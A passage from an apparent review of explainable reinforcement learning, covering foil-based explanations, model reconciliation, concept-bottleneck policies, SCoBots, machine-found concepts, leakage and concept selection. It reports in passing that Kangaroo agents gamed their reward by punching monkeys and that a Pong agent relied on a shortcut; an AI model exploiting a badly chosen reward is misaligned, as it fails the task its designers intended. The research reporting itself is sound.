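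The same reasoning applies to costs, except that $p$ is how often the action costs at least the claimed amount in general. If a fifth of all attacks cost 500 or more, three such attacks beside a skull raise a belief of 0.5 to $1/(1+0.2^3) = 0.992$.

Simple elimination discards the right answer if a classifier wrongly reports that a true precondition is absent during a successful move. If errors were random, the Montezuma classifiers' average error rate of 0.28% would cause this in about a quarter of searches with 100 successful moves. The researchers found that misclassifications sometimes emptied the list, which wrongly indicated that the vocabulary was too small. They changed the search so that a negative report only lowers a candidate's probability, by an amount that depends on the classifier's reliability. The search drops a candidate when its probability falls below 0.01.

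The assumption about other concepts is harder to guarantee. Suppose Joe needs a key to open a door. The concept "the key is gone from its ledge" will be true every time he opens one, although it isn't a precondition. If it holds in 60% of sampled states, ten opened doors raise the belief that it is a precondition to 0.994. If the user had included the true precondition, "holding the key", it would score higher because it holds in fewer states.

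The researchers checked the assumption in one Sokoban game. Each unrelated concept appeared about as often in states where an action worked as it did overall, with a difference of at most 1.8 percentage points. The similar assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 11 points. The calculations also treated the concepts as independent, although the researchers noticed that many of the concepts people suggested were correlated or described the same thing.

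### Tests in Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote four foils that fail. On the first screen, Joe walks right instead of jumping, steps off a ledge instead of using the ladder, or walks into the skull. On the fourth screen, he moves down while a crab is in the way instead of waiting. An action counted as a failure if it killed Joe, led to an unavoidable fatal fall or left him where he was.

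The researchers chose ten concepts for each screen and trained the classifiers on about 600 positive examples of each concept and twice as many negative ones. The average accuracy was 99.72%. The search found the intended precondition for all four foils within its budget of 500 samples. For the crab, its confidence was 0.86. (For the other three, the paper gives 0.511 as the lowest value but 0.504 as the average, and these can't both be right.)

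The researchers also made two versions of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In one, the player should turn on a switch before pushing the box. Pushing with the switch off costs 10 instead of 1 or, in a stricter variant, fails. In the other version, pushing from certain pink squares costs 10. This time the concepts came from graduate students who played the games and described what seemed relevant to particular actions. Six students supplied 25 distinct concepts for the switch game, and seven supplied 38 for the pink squares. The researchers kept 18 for the first game and 32 for the second, based on how often they occurred, and wrote scripts to label examples. Classifiers that worked from images of the game were more than 99% accurate on average. Again, the search found the right explanations, with a confidence above 0.99 for the costs.

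These results show that the search can pick the right concept from a list of 20 to 64 candidates, including negations. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had deliberately included the concepts needed to explain the failures. The Sokoban test is more realistic because players suggested the concepts. But its rules were simple, and a player who noticed the switch or the pink squares had already found the key concept.

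Both games were also deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same result in the same state. The researchers suggest handling chance by running the foil several times and explaining the worst, best or most likely outcome, but they didn't test this. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* instead uses causal models to generate several kinds of explanation for systems whose actions have uncertain results.

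### Did the explanations help people?

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two kinds of user study with 100 students in total. In the first, participants saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the explanation they found more useful. When the foil failed, they chose between an explanation that named the missing precondition and one that only showed the state where the action failed. When the foil was costly, they chose between an explanation that linked the costs to concepts and one that listed the exact cost of each action.

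Nineteen of 20 participants preferred the explanation with the precondition. For costs, the main results table lists 16 of 20 as preferring the explanation with concepts, but the appendix lists 14. If people had no preference, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the completeness of the explanation they chose at 3.5 on average for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. The few who commented mostly wanted more information about the game, such as which actions would have worked in the failed state.

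The alternative explanations were weak. When a foil failed, the alternative repeated what had happened without giving a reason, so participants may have preferred any explanation that gave one. A third option with a plausible but wrong precondition would have shown whether people could tell a good explanation from a bad one. The researchers chose the plain alternative because it was shorter and they wanted to know whether people would find the extra information unnecessary.

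The second study tested whether explanations help people play. After learning five concepts and taking a quiz on them, participants played the Sokoban game in which the switch must be on before they push the box. They were not told this rule. Whenever they broke it, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read the missing precondition. The other saw a saliency map, made with the method of Greydanus and colleagues, that highlighted an area including the switch, and was told that an AI agent would focus on the highlighted parts.

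| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish (seconds) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 35.9 ± 9.7 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps). The group with saliency maps took three times as long but needed only about one and a half times as many steps, so much of the extra time went into reading the maps or thinking between moves. Times in this group also varied widely. If the ± values are 95% confidence intervals, as the appendix indicates, some players must have taken far longer than the three minutes they were given, and a few of them could account for much of the difference.

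The researchers collected 60 responses but discarded 12 from people who didn't report looking at the explanation. They don't say how many of the 12 came from each group. If people were more likely to ignore a confusing map than a clear sentence, removing them would change who was left in each group. All the participants were students, so people with less education or less experience of games might respond differently.

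The precondition stated the hidden rule in words, while the baseline map showed only where to look. The researchers knew of no other method that could explain the failure without extra knowledge of the task. But because the study compares a rule with a picture, it doesn't show that a rule found by this search works better than one a person would write.

### Explaining by correcting the user's model

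Pointing out a missing precondition helps because it corrects a user's belief about the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had already described explanation this way in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). In their account, a plan seems strange when it is the best plan in the agent's model of the task but not in the user's. Model reconciliation explains the plan by changing the user's model until the plan makes sense.

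One example is a robot called Fetch, which must carry a block to another place. The robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the risk sees no reason to tuck. The explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person knows this rule, they can see that the robot's plan is the most efficient one that works.

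Formally, if $\pi^*$ is the agent's plan and $\widehat{M}$ is the user's model after the explanation, the explanation is complete when

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

The left side is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. A program searches for the smallest set of corrections that meets this condition. A small set can leave other differences between the models. In the robot's model, moving also requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. If the person later learns only that the body must be lowered, the robot's plan will look wrong again, because in the person's model tucking doesn't lower it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it, but such explanations generally need to contain more information.

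Sreedharan and colleagues describe their method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty. Such a user knows of no preconditions or costs, so any foil (the alternative they ask about) might seem reasonable. The explanation adds to the user's model the one precondition or cost that rules the foil out.

This simplification makes the method more practical because the original version assumes the system has the user's model in PDDL, as well as its own, and people don't usually write down what they believe about a game. With an empty model, the system needs only the user's concepts and question.

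A system that assumes the user's model is empty can't choose an explanation based on what the user already knows. If a user knows skulls are deadly but thinks Joe is carrying a sword, the most useful answer is that he isn't carrying one. The system might instead explain that skulls are dangerous, although either answer would refute the foil. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

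The two methods also set different standards for success. A complete explanation, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, shows that no other plan is better in the corrected model, while refuting a foil shows only that this foil is worse. A user who learns why Joe can't walk left might next ask why he can't wait for the skull to move away, and the system would have to run a new search for each question.

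*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem, such as "Joe must not jump." A planner can then look for the best plan that satisfies the constraint. The user doesn't have to work out a complete alternative plan, but the approach needs a symbolic description of the task, which agents in this field usually lack.

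Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that researchers in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics should treat explanation as one general problem and share ideas. The method for foils is an early example of this sharing, since it applies preconditions, a concept from planning, to agents that have none of their own. Researchers are also addressing more kinds of questions. Boggess, Kraus and Feng, in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, developed ways to answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions about teams of agents that act without central control.

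### The task's rules and the agent's reasons

The search never examines the policy network, so its explanations describe the task and not the agent's decision. In the experiments, the researchers produced the foils by playing the games themselves, and in Sokoban they also produced the plans. They used the games' simulators as the model and trained a deep reinforcement learning agent only to make the saliency maps for the user study. The experiments therefore tested whether the method could recover a game's rules, not whether it could explain why a neural network chose a move.

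If the agent has learned its own model to predict the results of its actions, the explanation will contain that model's mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that ladders are deadly, the explanation will include a false rule about ladders. This could be useful, because a user who knows the game would spot the mistake. But many agents that play from pixels have no such model, so the samples have to come from a simulator or from recorded experience. The explanation would then describe the game and could not show what the agent had misunderstood.

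The researchers assume that the agent reasons correctly with its model, in which case its behaviour agrees with the rules in the explanation. Sreedharan and Kambhampati warn that current reinforcement learning methods often can't guarantee this. If the system presents a rule as the reason for the agent's choice, users may form false beliefs about how well the agent reasons. The rule is less risky as advice to someone working with the agent to find a better plan.

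The earlier paper *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that describes a robot's policy and answers people's questions about its behaviour. The system uses logical formulas over concepts to describe the states in which the robot takes an action. It works with hand-written controllers as well as policies from deep reinforcement learning, and Hayes and Shah report that it helps non-experts find faults. For Joe, a description might be "I move left when there is no skull on my left". Descriptions like this would reveal an agent that walks into skulls, which a list of the game's rules would not. But they wouldn't tell a newcomer that touching a skull is fatal, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that they don't explain why the agent chose one action over another.

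To connect a rule to the agent's decision, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest changing the concept named in the explanation and checking whether the agent chooses a different action. If Joe still jumps after the skull is removed, "no skull on left" is a correct rule of the game but probably not the reason he jumped. They also suggest training the concept classifiers on the network's activations instead of the game's memory, which would make them probes, with the same limits as other probes.

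## Policies that decide through named concepts

Concept-bottleneck policies compute each move from named concepts, so researchers use them to explain why an agent chose a move, which is not clear from the game's rules alone.

### Architecture and training

Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, built policies of this kind for teams of agents. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), describes the design in full. A concept predictor $f$ turns the state $s$ into a list of estimates $\hat{c}$, and a second network $\pi$ chooses the action $a$ from that list alone:

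$$\hat{c} = f(s), \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid \hat{c})$$

For Joe, the list might contain 0.97 for "skull on left" and 0.02 for "on a ladder". The second network never receives the pixels.

Both parts train together, as in the joint version of Koh and colleagues' image models, with the concept error again weighted by $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_j L_j(c_j, \hat{c}_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$, and $L_j$ measures how far the estimate is from $c_j$. $L_j$ is the squared error for graded concepts and the log loss, $-\ln p$, for yes-or-no concepts, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave to the right answer.

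An image classifier learns its concepts from a fixed set of labelled pictures, but an agent's own play determines which states it encounters. If Joe always dies at the first skull, the predictor is never trained on anything beyond it.

### Adding an unlabelled channel

Researchers can add a set of unlabelled activations, called a residual, to carry important information that the concepts leave out. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues tested policies with and without a residual.

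Their agents play a form of tag in which attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. Any player can tag an opponent who is close enough and in front of it, which removes that opponent from the game. The researchers trained only the defenders, against attackers that swept along the left side, swept along the right side or moved at random. The defenders received everyone's position, speed and orientation as numbers, so the concept predictor didn't have to recognise anything in an image.

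The vocabulary had five concepts. "Range" is true when an opponent can be tagged, "strategy" is the attackers' plan, and "target" is the opponent that a defender should chase. "Orientation" and "position" give the direction and distance of each opponent. The policies without a residual used all five concepts, while those with a residual used only range, strategy and target. The table shows how often the defenders won. In the "corrected" columns, a program replaced every wrong estimate with the true value at each step.

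| Game | Ordinary network | Three concepts + residual | Same, corrected | Five concepts, no residual | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2, simulated | 19% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 against 3, simulated | 16% | 55% | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 against 5, simulated | 31% | 32% | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 35% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the policies that used only concepts won most often. The researchers had chosen concepts that contain enough information to play well, and used labels to train the network to compute them. The ordinary network was a weak baseline. In the real-robot tests, it drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever the other team did.

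Another test isolates the effect of the residual, which the table doesn't do because it compares policies with different vocabularies. A policy with only the concepts range, strategy and target, and no residual, won 23% of the simulated games with two players a side. Adding the residual raised this to 51%, still well below the 83% achieved with the full vocabulary. The results varied widely between training runs.

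The residual makes the explanation less complete. In the two-player game, the policy had 9 concept activations and 23 unlabeled ones in the residual, so a user who reads "target: robot 2" can't tell whether the target decided the move. Zabounidis and colleagues expect a policy to rely less on its concepts as the residual grows, but they left a full test for future work.

They tried to keep the concept and residual channels separate by "whitening" the activations, which reduces the correlation between them. But uncorrelated values can still share information. Suppose a concept is −1 when an opponent is on the left, 0 when it is straight ahead and 1 when it is on the right, all equally often. A residual unit that equals the square of the concept has zero correlation with it, yet the unit is 0 only when the opponent is straight ahead.

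A user also cannot correct a residual, because nobody knows what its values should be. This mattered when the researchers moved the policies from simulation to real robots, which move differently. The mean squared error for orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48, a typical error of about 107 degrees instead of 18. Always guessing "straight ahead" would do about as well if opponents were equally likely to be in any direction. With its concepts corrected, the concept-only policy won 19 of 20 games instead of 5. The policy with a residual went from 2 wins to none, and the researchers think it failed because orientation and position were not among the concepts they could correct.

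A program made these corrections at every step, which no human operator could do. The result is most useful for diagnosis because it shows that the concept predictor caused most of the damage and that the part that chooses actions still worked.

The researchers also forced concepts to particular values. With "range" fixed at 1, defenders in simulation became much more likely to tag, even when no opponent was in range. Fixing "strategy" to "left" or "right" moved the team to that side. When both defenders had to take the same "target", they won less often. These effects fit the concepts' names, so the policy uses the concept units roughly as a user would expect.

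### Studying teamwork through interventions

Grupen and colleagues used concept interventions mainly to find out how agents work together. In one game, two agents cook tomato soup in a shared kitchen. The researchers trained ten policies with $\lambda = 0.1$ and tested them in a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, where the agents could cooperate or cook separately.

To test whether the agents relied on their estimates about their teammates, the researchers overwrote those estimates with fixed values. The reward collapsed for a pair in which one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes and delivered the soup. It stayed the same for another pair, in which each agent cooked on its own side.

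They then overwrote one concept at a time for the cooperating agents, and only the teammate's orientation mattered. A fixed orientation might be an unusual input that would disrupt any policy, so they repeated the test with orientations that occur in normal play and got the same result. Policies trained without the orientation concept relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup. According to *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, such agents tend to fail with unfamiliar partners partly because they depend on a single signal.

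The same method can identify a "lazy" agent, one that contributes nothing to the team. The researchers overwrote an agent's estimates about itself, such as its own position. If the team's reward didn't fall, they concluded that the agent wasn't contributing. When they did this to an agent that never moved, the reward stayed the same.

An unchanged reward can be misleading, however. A cook that fetches a dish whenever the pot contains three tomatoes is coordinating with its teammate through the pot, without using any concept about the teammate. The thesis therefore restricts its claim to agents that use signals from each other directly. Similarly, an agent that follows a useful fixed routine would appear lazy, because its actions don't depend on its estimates.

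In larger teams, the researchers overwrote each concept in each agent, recorded everyone's rewards, and fitted a graph that links interventions with similar outcomes. One test used Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The graph linked Agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution with its estimate of Agent 4's orientation. The researchers concluded that Agent 1 was waiting for Agent 4 to leave and clean the river, then eating the apples that grew where Agent 4 had been. Disturbing either estimate made Agent 1 collide with Agent 2, so both lost reward. Agents 1 and 2 tended to lose reward together under interventions, which had suggested that they were coordinating, but the graph showed no link between their concepts about each other.

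A link in the graph means only that two interventions have similar consequences. The thesis illustrates the method with a game in which two agents each pull a lever and earn a point for choosing the right one. If both are right, Agent 1 can earn another point by choosing the correct one of two doors. Randomising Agent 1's choice of door lowers its score by half a point on average. Randomising Agent 2's choice of lever also lowers Agent 1's score by half a point, because Agent 1 then reaches the doors only half the time. The graph therefore links these two interventions. With ten doors, the losses would differ (0.9 and 0.5 points), although Agent 1 would depend on Agent 2 just as much.

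Grupen and colleagues report that their policies performed as well as ordinary ones. In *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Chen (2025) apply a concept bottleneck instead to credit assignment, which divides a team's success among its members during training.

### A readable policy that exposed a shortcut in Pong

In the policies described so far, the concepts have names, but a neural network still turns them into an action. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents), in which this last step is readable too.

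A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and a ball. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values. After training, the VIPER algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the values. In one state of the game Skiing, for example, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

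This design needs no concept loss, because the formulas compute the relations exactly. In the experiments, the object list came from the game emulator's memory, so the agents didn't have to recognise objects in the image.

The tree for Pong unexpectedly showed that the agent positioned its paddle mainly by its vertical distance from the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's programmers made the enemy follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may make the enemy's paddle a more reliable guide.

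Delfosse and colleagues tested SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, which choose their moves from pixels, on a version of Pong in which the enemy is invisible but still plays. Both dropped to the level of random play. Heat maps for the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible strategy. The ordinary agents might have failed simply because a screen without an enemy looks unfamiliar, so the researchers also used a version in which the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so that its paddle no longer tracks the ball. From the two versions, they conclude that the heat maps are not a reliable guide to the agents' reasons.

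To repair the SCoBot, the researchers removed the enemy from its object list and trained it again. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible enemy. It can't aim away from the enemy, since it doesn't know where the enemy is, but it wins with steep shots that are hard to return. An engineer could also train an ordinary agent with the enemy painted over, but would first have to suspect the problem, whereas the SCoBot's decision tree made it visible.

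The next table gives average scores in all nine games the researchers tested. For the "guided" SCoBots, the researchers chose a smaller set of concepts and, in some games, added extra rewards.

| Game | Ordinary network | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
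| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The SCoBots without guidance did about as well as the ordinary networks or better. Guidance helped greatly in some games, but in Boxing it lowered the score below the ordinary network's. These comparisons use a newer version of the games, in which the agent's last action sometimes repeats at random. On an older version, the same kind of ordinary network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues give no SCoBot scores for that version, so it is unclear whether SCoBots would match the ordinary networks there.

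The large gain in Skiing came from extra rewards that the researchers defined using concepts. They first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two nearest flags, and it learned to stop between them. Then they added a reward for speed. In Kangaroo, agents had been earning points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the baby kangaroo. A reward for moving toward the baby fixed that. The concepts made these rewards easy to write, but they didn't prevent the agent from exploiting a badly chosen reward.

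Decision trees depend heavily on having the right relations. A tree compares one value at a time with a fixed threshold, so it can't directly test whether the ball is above the paddle unless the difference in height is one of its concepts. Removing the relations hurt the trees in six of the nine games but noticeably affected the neural networks in only one, since a network can compute distances itself. The object-based approach also has no good way to describe the maze in MsPacman.

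### Copying an existing policy

Converting a network into a tree is an example of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) distils a trained policy into a concept-based one. Distillation is attractive when a good agent already exists, because the concepts don't constrain how the original agent learns.

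The resulting explanation is faithful to the copy but may not apply to the original. Suppose the original Pong agent follows the ball. A copy that follows the enemy's paddle would make almost the same moves in ordinary games, because the ball and that paddle are at nearly the same height. A high rate of agreement would therefore not show that the copy uses the same concepts as the original. Testing this requires comparing the two agents when the ball and paddle are at different heights, as in the version where the enemy stops moving.

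A user who replaces the original policy with the copy avoids this problem, because the explanation then describes the policy in use. In exchange for a readable policy, the user accepts any loss in performance.

### Concepts found by the machine

All these policies need people to choose the concepts. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, let an algorithm form them instead. Prism starts with a trained agent, records the activations of its network during play, and sorts them into 64 groups with a standard clustering method called K-means. Each group has a centre $\mu_k$, and a new state belongs to the group with the nearest one:

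$$c = \arg\min_k \lVert f(s) - \mu_k \rVert$$

Here $f(s)$ is the agent's list of 128 activations. A new policy then learns to choose actions from the group number alone. Pravetz calls the groups concepts, although they have no names. He built the system mainly to transfer skills between agents, by matching one agent's groups to another's.

The main tests used Go on a 7-by-7 board against the program GnuGo. The policy that saw only the group number won about 99% of its games, as did the original agent. Pravetz then replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever the position belonged to a given group. For group 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, the win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. For group 47, the most common at 33.0%, it fell only to 90.6%, so a group's importance doesn't follow from how often it occurs.

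The drop shows that good moves matter in the positions of group 16, but not what those positions have in common or that they share a single strategic idea. Replacing the moves with random ones also differs from removing a piece of knowledge, because an agent missing that piece would still play by the rest of what it knows. Pravetz describes 51.8% as close to random play, but an agent that plays entirely at random won only 3.5% of its games.

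GnuGo is also easy to exploit. One policy that preferred the same move in every position won 97.2% of its games against it, so a high win rate on this small board is weak evidence that an agent has learned strategy.

In another test, Pravetz assigned positions to the wrong group, and the policy chose a different move in 69.4% of 2,500 cases. He presents this as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's behaviour. But the policy's only information about a position is its group number, so the groups must affect its moves. The percentage measures how often different groups lead to different moves, and it could also be high for arbitrary groups.

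The groups are not very stable. Rerunning the clustering from different random starts produced groups that only partly overlapped, scoring 0.214 on an index where 1 means identical groups and about 0 means chance agreement. Another run might have no close equivalent of group 16. The method failed in Breakout, where the score fell from the original agent's 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz explains that similar frames can require opposite moves depending on the ball's direction, which the groups did not capture.

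To explain a Prism agent to a user, someone would still have to look at the positions in each group and find a description that fits them. Pravetz suggests pairing the groups with plain-language descriptions as a possible next step.

### Leakage

A named concept can also mislead if its unit carries extra information, called leakage, that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a policy for Joe has a unit for "skull on left" but none for the sword, and a user reads any value above 0.5 as "true". During training, the first network learns to output 0.6 when there is a skull and Joe has no sword, and 0.9 when there is a skull and he has one. The second network learns to jump at 0.6 and walk left at 0.9. The user sees "skull on left: true" in both cases, so the explanation can't account for the different actions.

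The concept loss does little to prevent this leakage. The log loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ in the first case and $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ in the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, using 0.6 instead of 0.9 adds only 0.04 to the training objective, while knowing about the sword may save Joe's life. Training will favour leakage whenever the gain in reward exceeds this penalty.

Leakage can also make a correct concept intervention worsen the agent's play. Suppose Joe has no sword and the unit fails to detect a skull, so a user corrects its value to 1. The second network treats any high value as meaning that there is a skull and Joe has a sword, so it walks Joe into the skull.

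A difference between 0.6 and 0.9 can also be harmless. The predictor may be less sure about a skull that is partly hidden, and a sensible policy might take that uncertainty into account. The user can't tell from the number alone whether the difference is harmless.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, they argue, a unit could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly.

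They add a loss term that makes each unit predictable from its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the unit toward 3 when the concept is true and toward −3 when it is false, before a function squeezes the value into the range from 0 to 1. A final value of 0.6 corresponds to 0.41 before squeezing, and 0.9 corresponds to 2.20. The penalty is half the squared distance from the target, so when the concept is true it is 3.4 for the first value and 0.3 for the second. Keeping the two values apart therefore adds much more to the loss. Training also adds random noise to the units, which makes small differences hard for the next part of the network to detect.

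They tested the remedy on five sets of images, leaving some of the images' properties off the list of concepts. They then measured how much information the units added about these properties beyond what the concepts provided. In the table, 0% means the units added nothing, and 100% means they removed all uncertainty about the unlisted properties.

| Images | Extra information, ordinary bottleneck | Extra information, strongest remedy | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, strongest remedy |
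|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two sets, the remedy removed the measured leakage, but task accuracy fell sharply. The listed concepts weren't enough to identify the object's shape, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy depended on information that the concepts didn't contain. On CIFAR-10, the remedy barely reduced the leakage. Concept accuracy hardly changed in any of the sets, so a user can't detect leakage by checking that the concepts are correct.

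A low leakage score can be misleading. With a weaker version of the remedy, the score for Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, yet the model still identified every shape. The units must still have leaked information about the shape, which the score missed because it measured only leaked information about the colours of the floor and walls.

Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting many concepts could increase the error of ordinary bottleneck models, an effect they attribute to leakage. With the remedy, corrections generally helped more. The study didn't test agents, so it isn't known how much reward a policy would lose, or whether the noise would make reinforcement learning less stable.

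Grupen and colleagues train the concept predictor and the action network together and pass graded estimates between them, so the objection applies most directly to their policies. Overwriting the orientation unit ruined the agents' cooperation, which showed that the unit mattered, but it may have carried more than orientation. Policies trained without an orientation concept relied on "teammate has soup" instead. They may have used the information about soup, or the soup unit may have begun to carry information about orientation. Testing whether a probe could predict orientation from it would help to decide.

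The policies of Zabounidis and colleagues have the same weakness, even without a residual. Forcing their "range" unit to 1 made defenders tag, but the unit's intermediate values could still have carried other information. Whitening doesn't prevent this, because it reduces correlations between units without restricting what a single unit contains.

SCoBots largely avoid leakage because training can't change the formulas that compute their relations. The shortcut in Pong was a different failure, in which the value for the enemy's paddle matched its name but the agent used it as a substitute for the ball. Training the object detector together with the policy could bring leakage back. In distilled policies, leakage also depends on whether imitation training can change the concept predictor.

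Prism passes on only a group number, so no intermediate values can carry extra information. But the groups have no agreed meaning to begin with. If someone named group 16 "corner under attack", any other property shared by the positions in that group would be leakage.

A simple test for yes-or-no concepts is to round every estimate to 0 or 1 before it reaches the action network and let the agent play. If Joe starts walking into skulls or stops using his sword, the policy was relying on more than the true-or-false values the user sees.

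## Choosing and labelling the concepts

Unlike an ordinary network, a concept-bottleneck policy requires someone to choose the concepts and label states with them. Experiments on games often hide this work, because the researchers already know which concepts matter and a program can read the labels from the simulator. A team building a robot would have to do both tasks itself.

Choosing concepts is hard because the value of one can depend on which others are chosen. In MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles, the agent has to find a key and open a door. Knowing where the door is helps only if the agent can first get the key. Choosing 11 concepts from 44 candidates gives more than 7 billion possible lists, and the sure way to compare them is to train a policy on each. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a way to choose a list without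 training all these policies.

### When a concept matters to a decision

Their criterion uses the action value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Suppose Joe's list leaves out "skull on left". The policy then can't distinguish a platform with a skull from a clear one, although walking left has a low action value in the first case and a high one in the second. Leaving out "has sword" makes no difference on the first screen, where Joe can't get a sword.

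For any two states, Raman and colleagues measure the largest difference in value for the same action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_{a} \left| Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \right|$$

The abstraction error of a list of concepts is the largest such difference between two states that the list fails to separate:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{s,s' :\, g(s) = g(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

$g(s)$ is the list of concept values in state $s$. A concept is relevant to decisions if dropping it from the list makes states with different action values indistinguishable.

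The example has four states, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The policy may use only one yes-or-no concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by three".

With the first concept, the agent can stay on odd numbers and move on even ones. If $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in state 1 or 3 forever has value $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. From state 2 or 4, the agent gets no reward for one step and then reaches a state with value 10, so the value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. No policy can do better, even one that uses the state numbers themselves.

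With the second concept, states 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so the agent must take the same action in all three. If it stays, it never earns anything from state 2 or 4. Moving right is better because the agent eventually reaches state 3, where it can stay. State 2 is then worth 9. State 1 is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, because the agent leaves a state where it should have stayed. State 4 is worth $0.9 \times 9.1 = 8.19$. Moving left gives the same average.

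| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by three" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

Ranking the two concepts by abstraction error gives the same order. States 1 and 3 have identical action values, and so do states 2 and 4, so $\varepsilon = 0$ for "even". The other concept merges states 1 and 2. Staying for one step and then playing perfectly is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so $\varepsilon = 1.9$.

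### How much the bound guarantees

Grouping similar states together is an old idea in reinforcement learning called state abstraction. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by it, and Raman and colleagues apply that limit to concepts:

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_c}(s) \leq \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

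The left side is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best policy that sees only the chosen concepts. In the proof, the right side comes from errors caused by merging states. Merging can shift the estimated action values by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because small discrepancies add up over later steps. An agent that compares two actions using these estimates can lose up to twice that amount. It may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the possible loss by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

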